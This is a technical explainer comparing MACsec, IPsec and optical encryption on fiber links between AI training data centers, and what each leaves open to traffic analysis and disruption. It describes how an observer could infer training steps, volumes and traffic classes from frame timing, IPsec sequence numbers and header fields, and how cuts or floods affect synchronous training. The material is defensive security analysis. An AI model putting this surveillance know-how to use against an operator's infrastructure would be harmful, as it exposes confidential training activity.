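# Traffic analysis, metadata and outages on encrypted links between AI data centers

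## What an encrypted link protects and what it leaves exposed

Companies that train large AI models have begun to spread a single training run over two or more data centers, which exchange data over optical fiber throughout the run. If two sites are several hundred miles apart, the fiber between them leaves the company's land and follows roads and railways, sharing pipes with other companies' cables and passing through huts and exchanges that other people can enter. The company therefore encrypts the traffic. An encryptor at the edge of each site, which may be a separate box or a function built into a switch, encrypts everything bound for the other site, and the encryptor at the other end decrypts it. The two encryptors form an encrypted tunnel.

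Such a tunnel keeps the data secret and lets the receiving site detect tampering. It does not prevent outages, since an excavator can still cut the fiber. It also leaves the metadata visible. Metadata is everything an observer can learn about traffic except its content: which endpoints are communicating, how much they send, when they send it, and the sizes of the packets (the addressed units into which networks divide data). Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from metadata without decrypting anything. How much it can reveal depends on the traffic, and training traffic is unusually regular.

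### Why a training run spans sites

Engineers prefer to keep a training run in one building because, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Link Budget for Learning*, all the chips have to exchange data with one another at every step. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In the arrangement considered here, each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. From that share it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange gradients, combine them and apply the same update, so that all the copies are identical again before the next batch. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the process as "a sequence of global barriers".

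This exchange is called gradient synchronization, and each cycle of computing on a batch and updating the model is a training step. Training is synchronous when every site waits for all the others before starting the next step. A gradient has one entry per model parameter, so at two bytes an entry, the gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes per step before any compression. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business Azure, explains that a slow part anywhere holds up the whole job while the rest of the GPUs (the chips that do the computing) sit idle.

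Microsoft says it built the second site so far away because of land and electric power, which made it attractive and "at this point necessary" to divide the work. Scott Guthrie, who runs the cloud division, writes in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* that large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells this capacity, but the limit appears elsewhere too. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings", though the buildings it describes are near each other. The paper's design keeps each copy of the model inside one building and puts different copies in different buildings, because communication between copies tolerates delay better than communication within a copy. When engineers divide a run this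 way, most of the traffic between buildings is gradient synchronization.

Google had already trained models across multiple data centers. *Gemini* (2023) describes doing this synchronously for the company's largest model at the time, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same for its successor, on several groups of 8,960 chips each. Neither report gives the distance between the sites, so they don't show whether Russinovich was right that nobody before Microsoft had needed to train across regions.

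Other motives include complying with laws that require data to stay in one country (*ScaleAcross*, 2026) and protecting sensitive data. *GeoPipe* (2025) proposes keeping the parts of a model that handle such data on the owner's premises while a public cloud runs the rest.

Some newer methods, known as low-communication training, let each site work alone for many steps and synchronize rarely, which changes both what an observer sees and how an outage affects training. But *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes near-perfect synchronization as the traditional way to train a frontier model, and a highly effective one, so synchronous training is the natural starting point.

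### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's family of data centers built for AI. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and the next month the company presented it as one half of an "AI superfactory". The other half, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, was not yet in service. Microsoft (2026) reports that equipment there came online in April 2026 and that the building was fully operational by June. The 2025 announcements therefore partly described plans, and they name no model that the two sites had trained together.

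The link between the sites is part of Microsoft's AI WAN, a wide-area network reserved for AI work. The company says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for this network, increasing its total fiber mileage by more than a quarter in one year. That is consistent with the "500,000+ miles of fiber" in Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability*. Guthrie calls the 120,000 miles new, but *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains more fully that Microsoft built some of the cables and had bought others years before.

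Microsoft's fiber mileage may represent fewer routes than it suggests, because the industry normally counts the miles of every strand in a cable. If Microsoft does the same, a single 144-strand cable about 830 miles long would account for the whole figure, and that is not much longer than the drive from Mount Pleasant to Atlanta. The real network is surely more spread out, since it serves sites across the country. Still, readers can't work out from the mileage how many separate paths join Wisconsin to Atlanta, which is what matters when one of them fails.

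A "dedicated" network may also run through pipes that Microsoft doesn't own. In July 2024 the American carrier Lumen (2024) announced that Microsoft had chosen it to expand the network between Microsoft's data centers. Randall's *Lumen secures billions of dollars in business* quotes Lumen as saying it would supply "a significant amount of installed dark fiber", meaning strands already in the ground that the customer lights with its own equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *Microsoft choses Lumen's fiber based Private Connectivity Fabric* (2024) adds that the deal mixes new and existing routes, that Lumen will "overpull" fiber where necessary (draw new cable into a pipe that already holds some), and that Microsoft keeps control of speeds, routes and redundancy. None of these sources states that the Fairwater traffic runs on Lumen's fiber, but they show how a company can have a private network in another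 company's pipes. Lumen (2026) reports nearly $13 billion of such contracts, including one to expand the fiber network of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Secrecy, tampering and staying up

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (the content stays secret), integrity (the receiver can tell if anyone has altered it) and availability (the link works when its owner needs it). Encryption provides the first two. Amazon's AWS documentation page *MAC Security in Direct Connect* lists confidentiality, integrity and proof of origin, but not availability, as benefits of MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between two directly linked devices. According to Microsoft's *Encryption overview*, Microsoft applies MACsec by default to Azure traffic that leaves its premises for another data center. This is meant to prevent wiretapping and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone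 sits between two parties and relays or alters what they send. The page covers Azure traffic in general and does not mention the AI WAN. It would be odd if Fairwater's traffic had weaker protection, but the page does not rule that out.

An encrypted link protects integrity with a short check value, which the sending encryptor computes from the packet and a secret key and attaches to the packet. The receiving encryptor repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the results differ, so an attacker on the line cannot insert false gradients into a training run. The attacker can still corrupt packets, and the sender must retransmit each one that is discarded. Losing packets is better for the model's owner than accepting altered ones, but encryption does not ensure that the link stays available.

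A link's availability depends on spare routes, spare equipment, and a margin of signal strength, not on encryption. Reddy notes that engineers design long-haul optical links to deliver error-free data 99.999% of the time, which leaves about five minutes of outage a year. The margin in that calculation covers a signal that weakens and drifts, but not a severed cable. An encryptor can slightly reduce availability because it adds another device that can fail and another pair of keys that have to match.

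None of the three properties covers metadata. Encryption does not change when bytes are sent, and it barely changes how many there are. Suppose two sites repeatedly compute for ten seconds and then exchange 200 gigabytes. The link alternates between quiet and busy whether or not the traffic is encrypted, so anyone who can measure its load can count the training steps. Some tunnels also add an unencrypted outer header with the addressing that carriers need to deliver the packets. An operator can hide volume, size and timing by padding packets and sending dummy traffic. These measures, called traffic-flow confidentiality (TFC), take up capacity.

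Official and semi-official guidance has concentrated on secrecy. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, limits its report on securing AI models to the theft of weights, though it calls integrity and availability important. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, include a passage on training across several data centers. They warn that attackers can target the connections, intercept traffic or launch man-in-the-middle attacks. Encryption is the standard defense against the last two. The passage does not mention traffic metadata or cut cables, problems that encryption does not solve.

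### Degrees of sharing

A link is shared if others own or run its fiber, pipe or switching equipment. Nearly every long link is shared by that definition, but some are shared much more than others. According to *GeoPipe*, training between data centers typically relies on shared regional and long-distance lines with limited bandwidth. Microsoft's dedicated strands are shared much less.

The most exposed option is to encrypt packets and send them over the public internet. A less exposed option is to have a carrier take them across its own routers (the machines that read each packet's address and pass it on), separate from the internet and from other customers. With a wavelength service, the customer leases one color of light on a carrier's fiber, and no carrier router handles the packets. With dark fiber, the customer also operates the equipment that sends the light, and shares only the conduit,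 the buried pipe that often holds several companies' cables.

| Link | What others own or run | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel over the public internet | Every router and cable on the way | Each network on the path sees the outer header and the size and timing of every packet | Anyone online can flood the tunnel's public addresses; a fault in any network on the path can slow or stop it |
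| Tunnel across one carrier's network | The carrier's routers and fiber | The same metadata, but only from inside the carrier or from a tap on its fiber | An intruder in a router can drop or delay packets; other customers' traffic can crowd them out; a cut stops them |
| Wavelength service | The carrier's fiber, amplifiers and optical switches | A tap or an insider sees that the wavelength is lit; whether its load shows depends on the layer of encryption | An intruder in the carrier's control system can switch it off; a cut stops it |
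| Dark fiber in a shared conduit | The conduit, the land and often the equipment huts | Someone who reaches the glass sees the light; the conduit's owner knows the route | One cut can sever every cable in the pipe |

Further down the table, fewer people can watch the link and fewer can interfere with it from a distance, but the danger from a cut hardly changes. A company may lease two fibers from two carriers and find that both run through the same conduit or cross the same bridge. These fibers form a shared-risk group, a set of links that a single event can cut together, so the second is not a backup against such an event.

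Private circuits are not necessarily encrypted, either. Microsoft rents customers private circuits into Azure under the name ExpressRoute, and its documentation states that traffic on them is not encrypted by default. Customers who want encryption must add it themselves. For connections over the internet, Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* describes encryption with IPsec, a standard that wraps whole packets.

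### Who might watch, and who might interfere

Someone who taps the fiber by bending or splicing it can copy some of the light without stopping the traffic, but learns only what encryption leaves visible. An intruder in a carrier's router can see the metadata of everything that passes through it, and can also discard or delay packets, without going near a cable. A remote attacker, even on another continent, can flood any address reachable from the internet with junk traffic until real traffic no longer gets through, but sees nothing on the link. Someone with a digger or a saw can cut the cable, either as sabotage or by accident, such as when a contractor uses an inaccurate map.

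An observer of the link would want to know whether a training run exists, how large it is and how far it has got, all of which a rival developer or an intelligence service could use. Some of this can be learned without access to the link. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings to put the computing equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin at 369 megawatts, equivalent to about 446,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. These sources do not show whether two sites are working on one job this week, when the job began or whether it has stalled, so an observer would have to look for signs of that in the link's traffic.

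The others can only cause delay, and training runs already tolerate a good deal of it. Hardware failures interrupted Google's Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. For the first Gemini, Google raised the share of time spent on useful work from 85 to 97 percent, mostly by recovering faster. A 100-day run at 97 percent loses three days to ordinary faults, so a saboteur would have to stop the whole run for another three days to double the loss. A flood or cut lasting an hour would add far less. But unlike losing a chip, losing the link separates a whole site from the job at once. In synchronous training, both sites then stop unless the software lets one continue alone.

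## Optical, MACsec and IPsec encryption compared

A gradient crosses the link as packets, which are commonly limited to 9,000 bytes inside data centers. At that size, a 200-gigabyte gradient fills about 22 million packets, each holding up to 4,500 two-byte entries. Each packet has an IP header with the addresses that routers read. On the packet's way out of the building, a switch places it in an Ethernet frame, which carries it only to the device at the other end of one cable. Optical equipment then loads a stream of Ethernet frames into the larger frames of the optical transport network (OTN), the system that carriers most often use to send data over long fibers.

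An operator can encrypt at any of these stages. IPsec encrypts the IP packet, MACsec encrypts the contents of the Ethernet frame, and OTN encryption encrypts the contents of the optical frame. All three can use AES with a 256-bit key, so the choice has little effect on the secrecy of the gradient, but it greatly affects what an observer can still see and how many places along the route hold the data unencrypted.

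### IPsec

IPsec encrypts data using the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP). *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines two modes. Transport mode encrypts the contents of a packet but keeps its original header. Tunnel mode, the usual choice between sites, encrypts the whole packet, including its header, and adds a new header containing the addresses of the two encryptors.

Routers along the way read the new header and forward the packet like any other. They don't need a key, because only the encryptor at the far site decrypts. IPsec therefore works over anything that carries IP packets, including the public internet. However, every network on the path can read the outer header and see each packet's size and timing. ESP rounds packets up to a multiple of four bytes, so an observer can subtract the fixed overhead to find the original size to within three bytes.

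A tunnel shared by many users can still hide some information about each user's traffic, because an observer sees only the combined traffic. According to IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, a draft revision of Kent's standard, this works only if enough traffic flows between the two encryptors, either naturally or because the operator generates dummy traffic. Without dummy traffic, a link between two training sites gets little of this protection, because one job may account for nearly everything on it.

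### MACsec

Under the IEEE (2018) standard, a MACsec device encrypts what follows the Ethernet addresses in a frame, including the IP header, but leaves those addresses readable. The device also inserts a tag, which identifies the key and numbers the packet, before the encrypted part and a check value after it.

With MACsec, outsiders can still see that a device has sent a frame, which addresses the frame carries and how many bytes it contains. IEEE lists traffic analysis among the things MACsec does not protect against. MACsec also does not send extra frames when there is no data to send, so while the two sites are computing and have nothing to exchange, the encrypted link carries only housekeeping traffic.

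A link with MACsec turned on may also be unencrypted or only partly encrypted. The standard permits a mode that checks integrity without encrypting anything. It also permits a setting, meant for early equipment that had to inspect packets before decrypting them, that leaves the first 30 or 50 bytes of the contents in the clear, which is enough to expose the IP addresses. Very fast links are unlikely to use this setting, because the newer versions of MACsec that suit them don't allow it. The original version can number only about 4.3 billion packets before it needs a new key, and a link running at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) with 9,000-byte packets reaches that limit in about 13 minutes. The newer versions use longer packet numbers, so they can go much longer without a new key.

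The bigger difference from IPsec is where decryption happens. MACsec protects a single Ethernet link and, as AWS notes, does not provide end-to-end encryption across several consecutive links. If a route passes through a router in a hut between the sites, that router decrypts each packet, holds it briefly in the clear and encrypts it again for the next link. A direct fiber or wavelength between the sites has no such router, so MACsec, like IPsec, decrypts packets only at the ends.

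A 2017 amendment recorded in IEEE's *802.1AE* provides a way around the hop-by-hop rule, using encryption devices that work across a carrier's Ethernet network. These devices leave the labels that the carrier uses to choose a service readable, and the carrier's switches forward the frames without decrypting them. But the carrier has to support this, and many connections don't carry MACsec at all. For instance, according to Tata Communications' *MACsec Encryption on AWS*, MACsec can't be used on the carrier's cloud-connection service, because AWS supports it only on ports dedicated to one customer and Tata supplies another kind. Tata offers encryption at the IP layer instead.

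### The cost per packet

MACsec adds 24 bytes to a packet when it uses the short form of its tag: 8 for the tag and 16 for the check value. Links with several senders need the long form, which adds 8 more.

IPsec adds more because it needs a second IP header. With AES in its usual mode (GCM) and the older IPv4 addresses, the additions are:

- 20 bytes for the new IP header
- 8 bytes for the ESP header
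- 8 bytes for a value that makes the encryption of each packet unique
- 2 bytes of rounding and 2 bytes that describe it
- 16 bytes for the check value

This makes 56 bytes for both packet sizes below. An IPv6 header is 20 bytes longer.

| Encryption | Bytes added | Share of a 1,500-byte packet | Share of a 9,000-byte packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, short tag | 24 | 1.6% | 0.27% |
| MACsec, long tag | 32 | 2.1% | 0.36% |
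| IPsec tunnel, IPv4 | 56 | 3.7% | 0.62% |
| IPsec tunnel, IPv6 | 76 | 5.1% | 0.84% |
| IPsec (IPv4) inside MACsec (short tag) | 80 | 5.3% | 0.89% |

At 400 Gbit/s, the 200-gigabyte gradient takes four seconds to send. With 9,000-byte packets, MACsec's short tag adds about 11 milliseconds and IPsec over IPv4 adds about 25. With 1,500-byte packets, they add about 64 and 149 milliseconds. Packet size matters more than the choice between the two, and an operator who can use large packets has little reason to worry about overhead.

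The public internet generally doesn't offer that option, since the usual limit there is 1,500 bytes, including any bytes added by encryption. A 1,500-byte packet becomes 1,556 bytes in an IPsec tunnel and no longer fits, so the sender has to keep its packets to 1,446 bytes or let the network split them. MACsec also adds bytes, and if they make a frame too long for the link, the device discards it.

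### Speed and delay

Encryption also adds delay. IEEE limits a MACsec device's delay to the time the link needs to send one maximum-size packet and four minimum-size packets. On a 400 Gbit/s link that accepts packets of up to 9,000 bytes, the limit is about 0.19 microseconds at each end. Light takes roughly 5,500 microseconds to travel 700 miles of fiber, so even several MACsec hops would not noticeably slow a training run.

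AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* describes MACsec as "near line-rate" and available on customer connections of 10, 100 and 400 Gbit/s. Adva Network Security, which sells optical encryptors, says in *Can you afford to operate your optical network without layer 1 encryption* (2024) that MACsec and IPsec have lower data rates than the several hundred Gbit/s of one encrypted wavelength. But a 400 Gbit/s MACsec port is in the same range as such a wavelength, and operators can run many ports side by side.

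Adva's point applies more strongly to IPsec, whose performance varies because it runs on anything from dedicated chips to ordinary software. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* describes an option that encrypts traffic between the machines of one training job and requires firewall rules for ESP, a protocol in the IPsec suite. AWS warns that the option can lengthen training, especially for deep learning, depending on how much the machines communicate. Gradient synchronization requires a lot of communication. However, the warning concerns machines inside AWS's own network, and an operator with dedicated hardware at the edge of each site might see a much smaller effect.

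Adva promises "ultra-low latency" for its optical encryption and elsewhere calls it "zero-latency". Ultra-low latency is plausible because the encryptor can prepare in advance the random-looking stream that it mixes into the data, but zero latency can't be literally true, since any device that processes a signal adds some delay.

### Optical transport encryption

An optical transport line sends fixed-length frames back to back for as long as it is on. *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025), from ITU-T, the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, describes the classic format, in which each frame has 16,320 bytes, 15,232 of them available for data. At 100 Gbit/s, one frame takes 1.168 microseconds. For faster signals, ITU-T has defined a newer format, FlexO, which builds a 400 Gbit/s signal from four parallel streams of frames. The equipment cuts the Ethernet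 stream into small blocks and distributes them to the four streams in turn. Our 9,000-byte packet becomes about 280 blocks spread across all four streams, with no marker outside the encrypted area to show where it begins or ends.

FlexO has an optional encryption scheme, FlexOsec. According to ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024), it encrypts the payload area, which carries the customer's data, and leaves the frame's overhead readable. The receiver can detect tampering with the payload and most of the overhead, but not with the alignment pattern that marks the start of each frame.

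Optical encryption hides the customer's IP and Ethernet headers, which are inside the encrypted payload, but it does not necessarily hide all other metadata. FlexO's readable overhead has room for identifiers of the two ends of the connection, as well as status and fault reports, so someone who taps the fiber may learn which two pieces of equipment it joins. Adva Network Security's *What is Layer 1 encryption* advertises protection for the entire bitstream, "including metadata", which is too strong as a general description of optical encryption.

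Optical encryption adds no bytes to individual packets. Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* explains that the check value goes into bytes the frame already reserves. The line runs at the same rate with encryption on or off.

The layer of the optical network that an operator encrypts determines where the data is decrypted. FlexOsec protects a single link between two optical switches run by one operator, which manages the keys. If a carrier runs it on a leased wavelength, each of the carrier's switches along the route decrypts the customer's data, and the carrier holds the keys. Simple regenerators, which long routes need to clean up a fading signal, can pass the encrypted payload through without decrypting it. ITU-T's long-reach FlexO interfaces cover up to 450 kilometers, so a 700-mile route built with them would need at least two regenerators.

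The alternative is to encrypt packets as they enter the optical network and decrypt them as they leave. *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* (2015) proposes this for links between data centers, because the inner container that holds the packets travels from end to end regardless of what happens to the outer frames. Equipment that encrypts at this level exists, but Electronic Design notes that cipher modes vary between implementations, so a customer may need the same maker's equipment at both ends. ITU-T was still receiving proposals on the subject recently, including Nokia's *B1T OTN applications* (2025), on "path layer secure transport".

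Either way, the two sites need dark fiber, or a wavelength service on which the customer or the carrier runs optical encryptors. This method does not work over the public internet.

### How a steady line hides its load

Optical frames follow one another without a break, so when the sites have nothing to send, the equipment inserts idle frames or idle blocks, standard patterns that the receiver recognizes and discards. If the encryptor comes after this step, it encrypts the filler along with the data. The cipher combines each block with a different piece of its random-looking stream, so identical idle blocks look different once encrypted, and nobody without the key can tell them from encrypted gradients.

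The two sites in the earlier example compute for ten seconds and then exchange 200 gigabytes, which takes four seconds at 400 Gbit/s. With MACsec, someone tapping the fiber sees almost no traffic for ten seconds and then 22 million frames. If the link instead uses optical encryption that also covers the filler, they see fourteen seconds of uniform noise and can't count training steps. This takes no extra capacity, since the line would run at full rate anyway.

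A steady transmission rate alone does not hide the gaps in traffic. High-speed Ethernet links also transmit continuously and insert idle blocks between packets, but MACsec does not encrypt those blocks. The equipment scrambles the signal to help the receiver keep time, which may make the signal look random, but the scrambling follows a published rule and an ordinary receiver undoes it. An observer can also see the gaps between encrypted packets when MACsec traffic is carried inside an OTN line that has no encryption of its own.

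ITU-T's description of the frames suggests that the capacity assigned to the customer must also stay constant. OTN lets an operator enlarge or shrink certain containers while they are in service, in steps of roughly 1.25 Gbit/s, but doing this to follow demand would reveal it to anyone who can read the allocation. FlexO likewise marks unused 100 Gbit/s streams as unequipped. Lighting more wavelengths at the start of a large run would be the crudest way to reveal demand, because the number of lit wavelengths sets an upper limit on the traffic.

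Some readable overhead is less of a risk than it looks. For certain signals, each frame carries a count of how many blocks hold customer data and how many are stuffing. When the customer's signal is Ethernet, idle blocks also count as data, so the number varies with tiny differences between two clocks, not with the traffic load.

When a signal fails or an operator locks a port, the equipment can replace the frame's contents with a fixed alarm pattern, and the overhead has fields for reporting faults on the customer's side. A tap could therefore reveal that a site had dropped off the link, but not whether a working link was busy.

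The last condition is the observer's position. Link-by-link encryption ends inside each of the carrier's switches, where the idle blocks are recognizable again. An intruder there can measure the load as easily as on an unencrypted line. Site-to-site encryption hides the idle blocks from the carrier too, if the customer holds the keys.

### What the cloud companies say they use

Microsoft encrypts traffic between Azure data centers with MACsec by default, using the underlying network hardware. If MACsec is the outermost layer of encryption on a fiber, anyone who taps that fiber can see the size and timing of every frame.

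Amazon Web Services (AWS) encrypts all traffic between its data centers, whether they are in the same region or in different ones (AWS 2025). AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* adds that traffic between regions is encrypted "at the physical layer" before it leaves the company's secured facilities. AWS lists both optical encryption and MACsec as physical network encryption, but does not state which links use which. The choice hardly affects the secrecy of the data, but it determines whether someone tapping the fiber can see the timing of a training run's traffic.

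AWS encrypts traffic between regions twice if that traffic uses one of the company's standard ways of joining private networks. It encrypts the data first in the virtual network, before the data leaves the building, and again on the physical link.

Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* describes a service that encrypts only the connection between a customer's router and the edge of Google's network. Google says the service does not encrypt traffic within its network and recommends adding IPsec or TLS, the encryption that websites use. The service does not apply to links between Google's own data centers, so its limits do not show that those links are unencrypted.

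### Using two layers

Two layers of encryption protect the content even if one layer has a flaw or its key is lost. An observer at any point on the route sees whatever metadata the outermost layer still in place there leaves visible.

Some AWS customers run IPsec inside MACsec on their private connections to get end-to-end encryption. On the fiber, MACsec covers the IPsec header, so a tap reveals Ethernet addresses instead of the encryptors' IP addresses. In a router, where MACsec ends, the IPsec header is readable again but the gradient remains encrypted. Neither layer hides packet sizes or the gaps between packets. Each adds a fixed or nearly fixed number of bytes, which an observer can subtract to recover the original size.

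MACsec or IPsec inside optical encryption is a better combination against traffic analysis. The optical layer hides the traffic load from anyone who taps the fiber, and the inner layer keeps the content secret in the carrier's switches if the optical encryption ends there. MACsec can do this only if the carrier passes its frames through without decrypting them. An intruder in such a switch would still see packet sizes and timing. To hide those too, the operator would have to encrypt the filler from site to site or pad the traffic.

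### Comparison

| | Optical (OTN) | MACsec | IPsec tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encrypts | The payload of each optical frame, with all packet headers and, if applied after filling, the idle blocks | The contents of each Ethernet frame, normally including the IP header | The whole original IP packet |
| What it adds | Nothing per packet | 24 or 32 bytes per packet | 56 bytes (IPv4) or 76 bytes (IPv6) per packet at the sizes above |
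| What stays readable | Frame overhead, which can include identifiers of the two ends and fault reports | Ethernet addresses and the tag; size and timing of each frame | Outer header; size and timing of each packet |
| Whether a fiber tap shows the load | No, if encryption covers the filler and the assigned capacity stays constant | Yes | Yes |
| Where decryption happens | At each optical switch, or only at the ends if the inner container is encrypted | At each router or switch; only at the ends on a direct link or with devices made for carrier networks | Only at the two encryptors |
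| Which links can carry it | Dark fiber and suitable wavelength services | Dark fiber, wavelength services and carrier Ethernet that supports it | Any IP network, including the public internet |
| Speed | Several hundred Gbit/s per wavelength, according to Adva | Up to 400 Gbit/s per connection at AWS | Varies from software to dedicated chips |
| Delay | "Ultra-low", according to Adva | At most about 0.19 microseconds per device at 400 Gbit/s with 9,000-byte packets | Varies with the equipment |

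## What tunnel encryptors leave readable in packet headers

The outer header of an IPsec packet holds more than the addresses routers need, and the encryptor copies some of the header's fields from the packet it has encrypted. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo, 2005; RFC 4301) sets the rules for building this header. Full MACsec or optical encryption on the same link hides all these fields from a fiber tap.

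The tunnel identifier and sequence number below belong to the ESP header, which follows the outer IP header and is just as readable.

| Field | How the encryptor sets it | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination addresses | Its own address and the other encryptor's | Which two sites are connected, and perhaps who owns them |
| Length | Calculates it for each packet | The original packet's size, to within three bytes |
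| Tunnel identifier (SPI) | Uses a number that the receiving encryptor chose | Which packets share a key, and when the key changes |
| Sequence number | Adds one for each packet | How many packets the tunnel has carried |
| Priority marking (DSCP), 6 bits | Copies it or uses a fixed value | How urgent the sender considers the packet |
| Congestion marking (ECN), 2 bits | Copies it | Whether the packet met congestion inside the site |
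| Don't-fragment flag, 1 bit, IPv4 only | Copies, sets or clears it | Whether the sender forbids splitting the packet |
| Flow label, 20 bits, IPv6 only | Uses a configured value | Nothing about the original packet |

With the inner header encrypted, an observer can't tell which of the sites' thousands of machines are exchanging the gradient.

### Counting packets by their numbers

IPsec numbers its packets so that the receiver can reject any that an attacker records and resends. Kent requires the counter to start at 1 for each new key and rise by one with every packet. Each direction has its own identifier and counter. Someone who captures two packets going in the same direction can therefore work out how many were sent between them. If they capture packet 3,000,000 and later packet 25,000,000, the tunnel has sent 22 million packets, which is the 200-gigabyte gradient from the earlier example.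 Someone who can observe the link only for a moment each minute can still track the traffic volume of the whole run.

ESP's original packet counter has 32 bits and, like MACsec's, forces a key change after about 4.3 billion packets. That is enough for 193 such gradients, or 45 minutes at one gradient every fourteen seconds. Fast equipment can use a 64-bit counter, but ESP transmits only the lower 32 bits. The visible number therefore still rolls over every 45 minutes, and an observer who checks it less often can't tell how many packets were sent.

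*Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026), a draft successor to ESP, would remove this limit on the observer by transmitting all 64 bits of the sequence number. If the encryptor counts up by one, as the draft recommends, the observer could learn from a single captured packet how many packets have been sent since the last key change. The draft permits other ways of increasing the number, which could make the count less exact.

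### Bypass, and what it costs to stop it

Bypass means letting information cross from the protected side of an encryptor to the outside without encrypting it. Operators allow it because a carrier can't prioritize urgent packets or report congestion to their senders using fields that the encryptor has hidden.

Routers use the DSCP to decide which packets go first when a link is full. Under Kent and Seo's rules, the sending encryptor copies the DSCP into the outer header, but an administrator can substitute a fixed value for the whole device or for each tunnel. *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (Briscoe, 2010) describes not copying as the default, but that is true only of the receiving encryptor, which ignores the outer DSCP so that nobody on the path can change priorities inside the site. Stormshield's firewalls also copy the value by default, according to the company's *Managing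 the DSCP field*. It advises customers to keep that setting unless they need high security, in which case the copied value is a risk because it can serve as a hidden channel.

If the operator gives gradients, backups and management commands different DSCP values, anyone watching the link can read each packet's category. Using a single fixed value keeps the DSCP from revealing the category, but the carrier then treats all packets alike, and a gradient may wait behind a backup. This matters little on a link that only one company uses, because a router inside the site can send urgent packets to the encryptor first.

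ECN is harder to give up. Routers with full queues normally drop packets, and senders take the loss as a signal to slow down. With ECN, a router marks the packet instead. The field has four values: one for traffic that does not support ECN, two for traffic that does, and one for "congestion experienced". Routers along the tunnel can mark only the outer header, so the far encryptor must combine the two headers' markings before discarding the outer one. Under Briscoe's RFC 6040, it passes on the more severe marking. If the original sender does not support ECN and the outer header shows congestion, the encryptor drops the packet, because loss is the only signal that sender would notice.

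An encryptor could hide the inner ECN value by always marking the outer header as not supporting ECN. Routers in the tunnel would then signal congestion by dropping packets instead of marking them. Over 700 miles of fiber, a round trip takes at least 11 milliseconds, and in synchronous training every site waits while the sender retransmits. Briscoe allows this setting only for compatibility with older equipment and forbids its permanent use, so an operator who used it to hide the ECN value would violate the standard.

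Under an earlier compromise, the encryptor showed whether the sender supported ECN but erased any congestion mark that the packet had picked up inside the site. The receiver still got the mark from the inner header, but carriers could no longer see congestion along the whole path, and a traffic-limiting scheme called pre-congestion notification would have cut off more traffic than necessary. The rule applied only to ordinary tunnels. IPsec tunnels already copied the whole field, so for some years they leaked more than ordinary tunnels even though they were built for secrecy. Briscoe calls this outcome perverse and resolved it by having all tunnels copy the field, since security specialists at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, had come to regard two bits per packet as a manageable risk.

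The don't-fragment flag controls whether a router may split a packet that is too large for a link along the route. If the flag is clear, the router may split the packet, and the receiving encryptor must reassemble the pieces before decrypting them, which is a heavy burden at millions of packets per second. If the flag is set, the router discards the packet and reports the problem. An operator who knows the route's size limit can keep every packet within it, and can then use the same flag value on all of them without any drawback.

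The flow label helps routers spread traffic over parallel paths while keeping each conversation on one path. Kent and Seo allow a machine that encrypts its own traffic to copy the label to the outer header, but they don't allow this for an encryptor at a site's edge, where labels from different machines could collide. A carrier may therefore treat the whole tunnel as one conversation and send it all down one path. The draft by Klassert and colleagues adds a readable session number that can distinguish flows inside the tunnel, and an option to leave part of the inner headers unencrypted for routers to read. These features could help carriers spread the load, but they could also let anyone watching the link separate the flows.

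### Separate tunnels for separate kinds of traffic

Giving every packet the same DSCP does not hide the mix of traffic if the operator puts each traffic class in its own tunnel. Kent and Seo advise senders to separate classes this way because replay detection can otherwise discard genuine packets. The receiving encryptor keeps a window of recent sequence numbers and rejects anything older. When urgent packets overtake ordinary ones in a shared tunnel, the ordinary ones may arrive too late and be rejected.

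Every such tunnel has its own identifier and its own counter. Suppose an operator uses one tunnel for gradients, another for checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and a third for management. The first counter jumps by 22 million every fourteen seconds, the second rises steeply a few times a day and the third rises slowly. An observer can easily guess the type of traffic in each tunnel from these patterns, even though it isn't labeled in the headers, and can count each type's packets separately. Kent and Seo warn that narrow tunnels are more open to traffic analysis than broad ones. On a link used only for training, a single tunnel with one DSCP value and a wide replay window would avoid the problem with few drawbacks.

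### Key-exchange and path-size messages

The encryptors agree on keys through a protocol called IKE (Internet Key Exchange), whose messages travel outside the tunnel because they set it up. The opening messages are unencrypted and list the algorithms that each encryptor offers. The encryptors then prove their identities in encrypted messages. Someone on the path can see when the tunnel was set up and learn a little about the equipment at each end.

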